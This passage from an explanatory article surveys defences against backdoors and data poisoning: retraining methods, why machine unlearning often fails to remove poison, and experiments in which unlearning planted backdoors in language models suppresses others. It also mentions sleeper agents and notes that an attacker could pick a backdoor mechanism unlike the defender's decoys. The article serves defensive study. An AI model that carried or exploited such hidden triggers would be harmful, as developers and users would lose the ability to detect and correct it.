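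Other methods try to erase the backdoor, then retrain the model. Fine-pruning removes neurons that the model doesn't need on clean data, then fine-tunes what is left. Selective Amnesia trains the model on clean data with random labels, which wipes out both the normal task and the backdoor, then restores the normal task with correct labels. OWASP writes that this can work without knowing the trigger, using clean data equal to 0.1% of the original training set, and that on MNIST it is about 30 times faster than retraining. MNIST is an easy task to relearn, so the speedup may be smaller on other datasets.

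### Why unlearning fails to remove poison

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen examples from a finished model without full retraining. It has mainly been used to honour requests to delete personal data, but a developer who has found the poisoned examples could also use it. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods under generous conditions, giving each the complete list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training.

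The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after an availability attack.

| Repair | 750 images poisoned | 1,250 images poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Train all layers further on the clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, a teacher-and-student method | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Train only the last layers further | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
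| Reverse the training steps on the poison | 10% | 10% |
| Retrain without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Some of the repairs did more harm than the attack. For example, reversing the training steps left a model guessing among ten classes. Further training on clean data came close to full retraining here, but typically failed against targeted attacks made with gradient matching. Reversing the training steps reduced the effect of targeted poisoning in the image model, but not in GPT-2, an old language model with 355 million parameters. None of the eight methods worked against every type of attack.

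A developer might not notice that unlearning has failed, because most methods passed the usual test, which checks whether an outsider can tell that an example was in the training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues made a stricter test by adding faint random noise to some training images and recording it. If the model's gradients still match the recorded noise after unlearning, the images still influence the model. None of the methods passed this test completely.

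They tested two explanations on simple linear models. Poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of random clean ones, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. The change is also nearly at right angles to the directions clean data pushes the model, so further clean training hardly reverses it. The toy filter with a backdoor is an extreme case, since clean emails never change the trigger's weight. Reversing the training steps on the poisoned emails would raise that weight, but it would also change the weights of ordinary words, which is how such repairs can ruin a model.

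These tests used small models, and other methods may do better. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, also found that how well they removed poison varied greatly with the attack and setting. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a *BadNets* backdoor when given only 10% of the manipulated data. The method weakens the parameters that matter much more to the poisoned examples than to the rest of the data. Schoepf and Foster refined it, cutting the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%.

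### Removing backdoors that nobody has found

Unlearning needs poisoned examples, which a developer who hasn't found the backdoor doesn't have. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested a way around this. They trained up to eight backdoors into each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One backdoor switched the output to French, another switched it to capital letters, and another forced a fixed sentence. They then removed one backdoor at a time by showing the model that backdoor's trigger followed by ordinary text, and checked how this affected the others.

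Removing one backdoor often weakened others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that controlled capital letters also suppressed the French one. A control run on clean text without triggers did not suppress it. The effect also appeared between backdoors planted at different stages of training. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor too.

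*BackFlush* (2026) uses a similar idea, adding known data to a suspect model and then making the model unlearn that data to remove unknown backdoors. Reversing the training steps removed the backdoors but also destroyed the model's watermark, a hidden signature that proves who owns it, so the method uses a gentler form of unlearning. Its first step compares the suspect model with a clean one, which many buyers don't have.

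It isn't clear how well planted backdoors represent an attacker's. Bouger and colleagues' triggers were all sequences of three unusual words, and the team made most of the backdoors itself in the same way. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for a backdoor that works through a different mechanism from the likely decoys.

Backdoors that force a fixed sentence are one known example. They kept working almost perfectly when the team removed other kinds of backdoors. The hostile sentence in the sleeper agents experiment is a backdoor of this type. Microsoft's scanner works best on fixed replies, so the two methods may complement each other.
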